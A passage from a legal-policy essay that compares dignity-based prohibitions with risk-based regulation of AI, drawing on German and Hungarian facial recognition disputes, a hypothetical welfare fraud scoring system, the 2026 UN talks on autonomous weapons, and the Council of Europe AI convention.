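The next German dispute began in late 2023, when journalists working on a podcast searched for Daniela Klette, a suspected left-wing terrorist who had been in hiding for decades. They ran her old police photograph through PimEyes, a commercial search engine for faces, and found her in pictures of a capoeira group in Berlin. Police arrested her a few weeks later. Kolain describes the security agencies' embarrassment that reporters could use a tool the police were not allowed to use.

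After an Islamist knife attack in Solingen in August 2024, the federal government proposed a "security package". It would let migration authorities compare a foreigner's photograph with publicly accessible pictures on the internet if they could not identify the person any other way. The federal police would get a similar power for faces and voices. The Bundestag passed both parts that October, after adding safeguards. The Bundesrat, which represents the states, then blocked the police powers because conservatives objected that the Bundestag had weakened them. The power for migration authorities took effect as section 15b of the Asylum Act.

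Critics of the package relied mainly on the right to informational self-determination, the same right at issue in 2023. Louisa Specht-Riemenschneider, the federal data protection commissioner, objected that the draft did not even outline how the technology would work, which left the agencies' powers too broad to be a proportionate limit on that right.

Section 15b may also conflict with the ban on untargeted face scraping, and Kolain expects it to reach the Constitutional Court or the Court of Justice. The authorities could argue that a search for one particular person is targeted, but software cannot find an unknown person's pictures without first processing many other people's. According to the Bundesnetzagentur's summary, the ban covers even temporary databases and those with a different main purpose. The authorities would therefore have difficulty defending a search that collects faces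 from the internet and deletes them a few minutes later. It is also unclear whether the ban covers those who use a database that a company has already scraped, or only those who build one.

Hesse instead based its state law on the exceptions in Article 5. In July 2025, its police began using live facial recognition in the district around Frankfurt's main station to look for missing people, trafficking victims and people suspected of planning attacks.

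The sharpest dispute outside Germany was in Hungary. In March 2025 its parliament restricted Pride marches and allowed the police to identify participants by facial recognition. Digital rights groups argued that the law breached the ban, because taking part was a petty offence, far less serious than the crimes for which Article 5 allows live identification. The government could answer that its system compared still images with a state database after the event. Under the Act, identification counts as live if it happens without significant delay, so the police cannot avoid the ban by waiting briefly, but nobody has established how long a delay must be to count as significant. The Commission said that it was examining the law. A very large crowd marched in Budapest that June, but the police decided not to fine the participants, so there were no fines to contest in court.

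### When EU law and Article 1(1) conflict

Many of these police powers would not cause a conflict between German and EU law even if Article 5 did not ban them, because the Act does not authorise everything it does not ban. Kolain explains that the police still need a national law that respects the constitution. Suppose a German statute let police sort demonstrators by religion based on their faces, relying on the law enforcement exception in the ban on biometric categorisation. The Constitutional Court could strike down that statute without questioning the AI Act.

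There is a real conflict only if Union law requires something that Article 1(1) forbids, or stops Germany from forbidding it. The software that scores callers could, in theory, create the second kind of conflict. The AI Act is meant to stop member states from restricting AI systems on their own unless the Act allows it. It allows stricter national rules to protect workers, but has no such general clause for customers. If the Constitutional Court held that some form of emotion recognition violated callers' dignity and that the state had to ban it, a company could argue that its system complied with European law.

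The Court explained how it would handle such a case in its decision of 15 December 2015 (2 BvR 2735/14), on the man whom Italy had sentenced in his absence. Union law normally takes precedence over national law, including constitutions. But the Basic Law lets parliament transfer powers to the Union only within the limits of the eternity clause. Parliament cannot abolish the guarantee of dignity, so it cannot authorize the Union to override it. The Court calls its check on this limit "identity review" because the check protects what the Court regards as the constitution's identity.

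The Court set demanding conditions. A complainant has to show in detail how the measure violates dignity in the particular case. The Court then tries to interpret the Union rule in a way that avoids the conflict, and asks the Court of Justice for an interpretation if necessary. It may declare the rule inapplicable in Germany only if the conflict remains, and no other German court may do so. In 2015 it did not reach that step, because it found that Union law, correctly interpreted, already protected the man.

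A German Constitutional Court ruling against a Union measure would apply only in Germany, and the measure would stay in force elsewhere. The Commission could sue Germany for breaking the treaties. It opened such proceedings in 2021, after the Constitutional Court had rejected, on grounds other than dignity, a Court of Justice judgment on the European Central Bank's bond purchases. The Commission closed the proceedings when the German government affirmed the primacy of Union law.

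Identity review would also be of limited use against police AI, because it protects only the core of the constitution, not every right that draws on dignity. A complainant who relied on informational self-determination, as in the 2023 case, would have to show that the practice also violated Article 1(1). A conflict is more likely over vehicle law, if the Court of Justice ever interprets the duty to minimise risks as requiring vehicles to steer towards the smaller group.

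## Dignity-based prohibitions compared with risk-based regulation

The AI Act combines a few bans with duties that increase with risk. Lawyers and campaigners disagree about whether dignity should play a larger or smaller part in it.

The most ambitious proposal, which hardly anyone defends in full, would replace risk regulation with dignity-based bans. The law would list prohibited uses of AI on people and leave the rest to existing law. The digital rights group Access Now came fairly close to this position in February 2021, when it argued that the Union should regulate AI on the basis of rights rather than risks. But it also wanted developers to assess how their systems affect human rights, so it did not want to rely on bans alone.

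A more common view is that most systems should face duties that depend on their risk, but some practices should be illegal however small the risk or large the benefit. Thomas Metzinger wanted such red lines in the European expert guidelines, and the data protection authorities wanted more of them in the AI Act. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement to UN talks, supports the same combination of prohibitions and regulation for autonomous weapons.

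Under the most modest proposal, courts and authorities would use dignity only to interpret rules that lawmakers had adopted for other reasons, not to create new bans. Álvaro Rodríguez Bereijo took a similar view when he told the Charter's drafters that, strictly speaking, nobody could sue on dignity. The European Commission mostly uses dignity this way in its guidelines on Article 5.

### The case for bans

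Suppose a prison secretly sells live video of its cells to viewers abroad and spends the money on better food for the prisoners, who never find out. Nobody is worse off in terms of harm, but most people would still think the prison had wronged the prisoners. Under the object formula, the wrong is that the prison used them to entertain strangers. A risk assessor would notice this wrong only after making the moral judgment that being watched is a harm in itself.

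A regulator could try to account for violations of dignity by giving them a very high weight, but enough small benefits will outweigh any finite number. Suppose the regulator counts one person's humiliation as 1,000 units of harm and a small convenience as one unit of benefit. A program that humiliates 500 people but gives a million users a small convenience causes 500,000 units of harm and a million units of benefit, so it passes. Popular software has far more users than that. Raising the weight only raises the number of users the program needs. Only an infinite weight would reject the program however many users benefit, and that amounts to a ban.

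Arguments from dignity are also attractive because their validity does not depend on the current state of technology, as Bernhard Koch points out in *Human Dignity and “Autonomous” Robotics*. Developers can answer a complaint about errors by making fewer of them, but they cannot answer the prisoners' complaint by improving the picture.

Supporters also say that clear bans are harder to weaken through lobbying. A company can dispute every year whether its product poses a "significant" risk, but it has much less room to dispute whether it scrapes faces from the internet. This holds once a ban exists, but before then lobbyists can concentrate on a single sentence. Metzinger blamed industry for the loss of his red lines, and governments obtained exceptions for their police in Article 5. Clear exceptions are also hard to narrow later.

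### Objections to dignity

In a 2003 editorial in the *British Medical Journal*, the American bioethicist Ruth Macklin made the best-known attack on dignity, calling it a useless concept. She argued that in medical ethics it either means respect for persons and their autonomy, in which case doctors can say that instead, or is a mere slogan. Respect for autonomy does not explain the German laserdrome ban in Bonn, since everyone had agreed to play. Dignity does add something there, but the ban is one of the hardest German results to defend. In the aircraft case, "respect for persons" would support the same judgment as "dignity" does. Macklin's criticism is therefore a stronger objection to the word than to most of the doctrine.

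Christopher McCrudden, whom the European expert group cited on the meaning of dignity, published a 2008 comparison of how courts around the world use the concept. He found a common minimum: every human being has intrinsic worth, others must respect it, and the state exists for the individual rather than the reverse. Judges disagree about what follows from this minimum. In 1975 the Federal Constitutional Court relied partly on dignity when it required the state to protect unborn life against abortion, whereas in 1988 Bertha Wilson, a judge of Canada's Supreme Court, cited dignity in voting to strike down an abortion law.

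In his 2012 book *Dignity*, the political philosopher Michael Rosen traced part of the confusion to the word's history. People have used it for high rank, the inner worth of every person, composed behaviour and respectful treatment, and they easily switch between these meanings. If a robot washes a frail man clumsily but stops whenever he objects, he may feel undignified, and a legislature that banned whatever looks undignified would probably ban the robot. Yet whoever runs the robot has respected his will. If an insurer politely refuses him cover because of a profile that he can neither see nor contest, he keeps his composure, but the insurer has done more than the robot's operator to deny his standing as a subject.

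Bans can also hurt the people lawmakers want to protect. Manuel Wackenheim, the man whom customers threw in French nightclubs, took his case to the UN Human Rights Committee. He argued that the ban injured his dignity, because dignity consisted in having a job and France had no other work for him. The Committee rejected his complaint in 2002. A ban on artificial companions could similarly hurt a housebound woman who knows she is talking to a program and wants to continue. Lawmakers can avoid most such cases by banning only what people do to others without valid consent. But they could then do little about the trade in personal data that de Hingh compares to selling a kidney, because users agree to it.

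Most software faults have nothing to do with dignity in the German sense. If a program that reads mammograms misses one tumour in ten, women may die, but nobody has denied their standing as subjects. Someone still has to decide whether that rate is acceptable and who checks the scans, and the object formula doesn't help with either decision. This defeats the proposal to replace risk regulation with bans, but not the proposal for a cap, whose supporters also want other rules for ordinary faults.

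A list of named practices is a good answer to the charge of vagueness, because people can support a ban without defining dignity or agreeing on the reason for the ban. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this an incompletely theorised agreement. A Kantian can support the ban on predicting crimes from personality because people should not be blamed for choices they have not made. A statistician can support it because the predictions are poor, and a civil libertarian because they give the police too much power.

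Supporters of a list of banned practices can agree on the list without agreeing on what dignity means, until an official has to classify a borderline tool. The official then needs to know what the ban is for, and the supporters disagree again. However, they disagree only about a few borderline tools rather than the whole law, and officials who apply terms such as "significant risk" have the same trouble. The vagueness of dignity causes the most difficulty when the rule is simply "do not violate dignity", and nobody has proposed fining software companies under such a rule.

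### Risk regulation and its critics

The case for grading rules by risk starts from Article 5(4) of the Treaty on European Union, which forbids Union action that goes further than its objectives require. If duties increase with risk, makers of harmless products avoid most of the paperwork, and authorities can concentrate on the systems most likely to hurt someone. Martin Ebers calls risk-based regulation the right approach in *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

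Ebers argues that the AI Act does not follow a risk-based approach. In his view, lawmakers did not weigh risks against benefits, relied too little on empirical evidence, and assigned systems to fixed categories instead of classifying them case by case. He believes this led to too much regulation in some areas and too little in others. Ebers acknowledges support from CCIA Europe, an association of technology companies, which has an interest in lighter rules, although a consumer group could also object to the thin evidence.

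Ebers proposes his remedy for the high-risk categories. If lawmakers also applied it to the prohibitions, the presumption against the banned practices would become rebuttable, and a company that sells social scoring could defend it with a good enough study.

Tobias Mahler, a legal scholar in Oslo, found two different ideas behind the word "risk" in the 2021 proposal. Lawmakers made a political judgment when they sorted uses of AI into tiers, aiming to keep the burden on companies proportionate. Companies with high-risk systems then have to manage the risks of their own products, which resembles risk management in engineering.

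Claudio Novelli and colleagues tried to sort systems by risk more systematically. They proposed assessing each system in a realistic scenario, using factors borrowed from climate change reports: the hazard, people's exposure and vulnerability to it, and how well someone can respond. The same chatbot might then be low-risk in a museum and high-risk in a psychiatric clinic. Their last step is a proportionality test that balances the values at stake. This method is an improvement for ordinary products, but it has no separate place for absolute limits. Dignity would be weighed as one value among others unless lawmakers had already banned certain practices.

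It is also doubtful how far anyone can measure a threat to a right. Grozdanovski and Jerome De Cooman make this point in "Forget the Facts, Aim for the Rights!", arguing that the Union has largely given up empirical knowledge as the basis for deciding which AI is risky. A toxicologist can estimate how many people a given dose of a chemical will make ill. No similar experiment can show how likely a recruitment program is to violate equality, because whether a rejection is a violation is a question of law. Researchers can count how often the program rejects women, which helps a great deal in assessing discrimination, but it is hard to think of anything comparable to count for dignity.

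Alessandro Mantelero's criticism of the law in *The AI Act* (2025) is the opposite of Ebers's. He calls the law a compromise that tolerates "acceptable" risk, so a company may sell a system even if the risk remains high. He considers the GDPR stricter because it bars data processing from the market if a high risk to people's rights remains. He also finds no clear method in the AI Act for assessing effects on fundamental rights, and doubts that technical standards bodies are the right ones to supply it.

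Mantelero explains the leniency with historical precedents. Steam engines often exploded in the early Industrial Revolution, yet lawmakers imposed strict liability only once safety measures had become cheaper. Lawmakers were similarly lenient with early internet providers. Europe also has few strong AI companies, which makes its lawmakers reluctant to burden the industry. If he is right, later AI laws will be stricter than the first.

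The two critics agree about the fixed list of high-risk uses. Mantelero thinks a closed list suits a fast-moving technology badly, and he notes that lawmakers had to make last-minute changes for large language models. He also thinks the list is broad enough to catch harmless products, such as software that automates part of marking an exam. But he doesn't want to replace it with more bans, and writes that some red lines and a general reference to human rights fall well short of human-centred AI. He would prefer principles written specifically for AI, and for affected people to take part in assessing its effects on rights. His position therefore differs from all three proposals about dignity.

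### A welfare office looks for fraud

The two approaches diverge in a hypothetical case where a city pays basic welfare to 100,000 households, 1,000 of which commit fraud. Software scores every household and flags 800 of the fraudulent ones, along with 4,950 (5 per cent) of the 99,000 honest ones. As a result, 86 per cent of the 5,750 flagged households are honest.

Under risk regulation, a lot depends on what the office does after the software flags a household. If it sends each flagged household a letter asking for a payslip, it causes 4,950 honest households some annoyance. If it suspends payments, some of them cannot pay the rent. The AI Act lists systems that public authorities use to decide on welfare benefits as high-risk. Once the duties for high-risk systems apply, the supplier will have to document and test the software, and the office will have to provide human oversight and assess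 the effects on fundamental rights. For a risk regulator, it would be a great improvement if the supplier then reduced the false-alarm rate from 5 to 1 per cent. The software would flag 990 honest households instead of 4,950, and their share of all flagged households would fall to 55 per cent.

Under the object formula, it makes no difference whether there are 990 of these households or 4,950. Whether scoring treats them as mere objects depends on how the system is designed.

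| Change to the invented system | Under a dignity-based prohibition | Under risk-based regulation |
|---|---|---|
| It compares the income people declared with tax records, and an official checks each case | Lawful, since the office is testing what people themselves stated | Allowed, with duties on testing, documentation and oversight |
| False alarms fall from 5 to 1 per cent | No difference | Much easier to justify |
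| It adds water use and social media posts | Much closer to a ban, even if accuracy improves | Easier to justify if accuracy improves |
| It flags immigrants more often because of biased past data | Clear only if the office treats origin as grounds for suspicion | Testing can reveal the bias, and the supplier must deal with it |
| It stops payments without a hearing | Probably unlawful at any error rate | More severe, but faster appeals could reduce the risk |

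The last row has some support in German case law. In 2010 the Federal Constitutional Court derived a right to a dignified minimum existence from Article 1(1), together with the principle of the social state. An office that cut off a family's minimum on the basis of a score, without hearing them first, would have to explain how it still regarded them as people with rights against the state, and a lower error rate would not explain that.

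A dignity-based prohibition works worst against biased data, because the officials using the software may have no bad intention and may not even know about the bias. The affected households need somebody to test the software on people like them, and risk regulation imposes a duty to test.

In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague stopped SyRI, a Dutch system of this type that linked government files to find likely welfare fraud. The court used neither approach in pure form, but applied an ordinary proportionality test. It held that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life because it was not transparent or verifiable enough to strike a fair balance between that right and the fight against fraud. Courts can therefore stop some of the practices that worry defenders of dignity without a prohibition, though the state can try again with a better-drafted law.

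### Clarity, coverage, adaptation and enforcement

Bans have an advantage in clarity, but it has little to do with dignity. The ban on face scraping is clear because lawmakers described an activity. The ban on manipulation is much less clear because a lawyer has to estimate whether harm is "significant". The high-risk list also names uses, so companies can mostly tell whether it covers them. Rules are clear when lawmakers name the activities or uses covered, which they can do under either approach.

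Risk-based regulation covers much more than dignity-based prohibitions do. It applies to wrong diagnoses, faulty brakes and biased hiring, which make up most of the damage that software does. It is weak where a practice wrongs people without causing measurable harm, as in the prison example, but a short list of bans can deal with those cases.

The two approaches are more evenly matched in adapting to new technology. A ban on a type of conduct still applies as the technology improves, because it doesn't depend on how accurately a system works. But lawmakers have to identify the conduct first. The Union banned AI-generated nude images only after a public scandal, whereas an open duty to assess risks would have covered the generators from the start, at least on paper. The AI Act loses part of this advantage because its list of high-risk uses is closed. The Commission can amend the list without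 a new law, which is faster, though Mantelero worries about the democratic legitimacy of leaving such a decision to the Commission alone.

The difficulty in enforcing a ban is detecting violations. To prove one, an authority has to show only that a company did the forbidden thing, not that it caused damage or exceeded an acceptable level of risk. An inspector who suspects that software infers employees' emotions needs its technical documentation and records of its use, which companies must keep for high-risk systems. But a company that sells a banned system is unlikely to declare that it belongs in any regulated class, so inspectors depend on complaints as well as this paperwork. There have been too few cases under Article 5 so far to tell how well this works, but the reliance on risk-regulation paperwork suggests that bans would be hard to enforce without risk regulation around them.

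### The dignity argument against autonomous weapons

Risk-based regulation has much wider international agreement than dignity-based prohibitions, but countries can easily agree on the word "risk" because it commits them to so little. Ebers lists a declaration that 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed at Bletchley in 2023, along with texts from the G7 and the OECD and several national schemes. The Bletchley text calls for countries to classify risks "where appropriate" and in line with national circumstances. Two of Ebers's other examples have since lapsed. President Trump revoked the American executive order in January 2025, and the Canadian bill died in the same month when parliament's session ended.

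Autonomous weapons are a harder test, because governments have spent more than a decade discussing whether to ban them and campaigners have relied heavily on dignity. The *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the UN Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), describes such a weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks.

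The International Committee of the Red Cross collected some of the main statements of the dignity argument in a 2018 blog post, *Autonomous weapon systems*. The philosopher Peter Asaro claimed that dignity, along with morality, justice and law, requires a prohibition on autonomous weapons. Christof Heyns, a former UN expert on unlawful killings, called the use of force by unmanned systems in law enforcement an "affront to human dignity". Both men argued elsewhere that a decision to kill has to come from someone who can understand what a life is worth. In their view, a machine lacks that understanding and so treats the person it kills as an item that matches a description.

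Dieter Birnbacher, a philosopher in Düsseldorf, rejected this argument in *Are autonomous weapons systems a threat to human dignity?* (2016). He argued that it makes no difference to the victims whether a human or a machine kills them. Others have added that an artillery shell does not recognise anyone's humanity either, and that gunners have long fired at people they could not see. If lack of recognition violates dignity, so does much of conventional warfare. Defenders of the dignity argument can reply that a gunner decides to fire, but an officer also decides to launch an autonomous weapon.

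Daniel Lim (2019), in *Killer Robots and Human Dignity*, observes that merely asserting a threat to dignity begs the question. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* specifies that opponents have to name a feature that all autonomous weapons have, that no other weapons have, and that always conflicts with dignity. Opponents have not agreed on one. Koch adds that imprecise weapons have left many people to die slowly and in misery, so a weapon that killed at once might be preferable on grounds of dignity.

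The 2006 aircraft judgment offers a more specific argument than Heyns or Asaro did. The hijackers remained subjects partly because they could still end their attack. Applied to war, this would mean that a fighter must be able to stop the attack on him by surrendering. A weapon that fires at anyone with a rifle-shaped heat signature denies him that possibility and treats him as a target whatever he decides. This explains why an artillery shell and a device that hunts individuals might differ with respect to dignity. But the argument condemns only weapons that cannot recognise surrender, so it could permit a weapon that can. *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons Put Human Dignity First* seeks an argument less open to "technological fixes", but such an argument has to return to the claim that only humans should decide on life and death, which Birnbacher disputes.

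The computer scientist Amanda Sharkey (2018) accepted that autonomous weapons can offend against dignity in several ways, but noted that other weapons do too. Her advice on the dignity argument is perhaps the most sensible: rely on several kinds of objection together, including doubts about whether autonomous weapons can comply with the laws of war and fears that they make war more likely.

### What governments agreed in 2026

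The diplomats have made little use of the concept of dignity. The word does not appear in the UN group's draft of December 2025, which mentions the principles of humanity, the dictates of public conscience and "ethical considerations". The draft prohibits weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, that cause unnecessary suffering, or whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit. The rest covers control measures, most of which resemble product safety rules: limits on the duration, area and number of attacks, testing, training, and a way to switch the weapon off.

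In its January 2026 *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Human Rights Watch objected that the prohibitions largely repeat existing law. It asked for a ban on systems that target people, for reasons that included the loss of human dignity and algorithmic bias.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants the same ban but argues for it on grounds of risk. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026) proposes prohibiting any autonomous weapon that is triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile represents people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not create a significant risk of unlawful attacks on civilians, the wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also fears that police forces would adopt them and that armed groups and criminals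 would obtain them. The paper uses these risks to justify an absolute prohibition and does not mention dignity.

The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. At a meeting the following week, the chair called the result monumental, according to the United Nations transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria welcomed the common ground but complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute and that the group had deleted important paragraphs. Russia saw no convincing reason for new restrictions or prohibitions and argued that the weapons could reduce the harm of war. In another United Nations transcript, Turkey said it understood that the wording on human judgement creates no new legal standard and is not a step towards a treaty.

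The review conference in Geneva then had to decide how to act on the report. It meets under a convention on conventional weapons, and any of the convention's 128 member countries can block a decision. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating binding rules. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, but that opposition from the United States, Russia and others prevented a mandate for treaty negotiations. On 21 November the conference instead gave the expert group two more years to draft an instrument, and left open whether it will be binding. In ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), the UN's head of disarmament, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome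 a significant achievement but also a glass "half full or half empty".

The group did not adopt a dignity-based ban because countries that want the weapons have a veto, and no choice of argument would have changed that. The Red Cross left dignity out of its case for a ban on targeting people, and the group did not adopt that ban either. States that build the weapons did accept requirements for testing and control, though nobody had decided whether these would be binding. A ban on weapons that target people would have required some of these states to give up a weapon they want.

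### The Council of Europe's convention on AI

In May 2024 the Council of Europe, the Strasbourg organisation behind the European Convention on Human Rights, adopted a treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Countries outside Europe helped negotiate it and may join. Ebers describes it as combining general principles with a risk-based approach, under which countries must identify, assess, prevent and mitigate risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

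Dignity is one of the treaty's principles, and Article 7 requires each party to adopt or maintain measures to respect human dignity and individual autonomy wherever AI is used. The official explanation of the article warns against reducing people to mere data points, which restates the object formula for digital systems. But the treaty contains no list of prohibited practices. Each country must assess whether it needs a moratorium or ban on uses it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. One country could therefore ban social scoring while its neighbour permitted it after making the required assessment, and both could comply. The treaty does not cover national defence, so it does not restrict autonomous weapons.

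The drafters began with a broader approach. Mantelero recalls that the Council of Europe's early work centred on ethics and human rights, and that a more risk-focused approach later replaced it. The European Union contributed to this change. Ebers notes that its negotiators had instructions to push for a risk-based approach fully compatible with the AI Act. The Union had placed its own bans within a scheme of risk levels, but it exported the scheme without the bans.

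Someone in the European Union can complain to the authority that a company has broken a specific prohibition, and the authority can fine the company. Under the treaty, a person must instead persuade a national court that a general duty to respect dignity should influence how it interprets some other law. Countries with such different courts may be unwilling to sign a treaty that gives dignity a stronger role.
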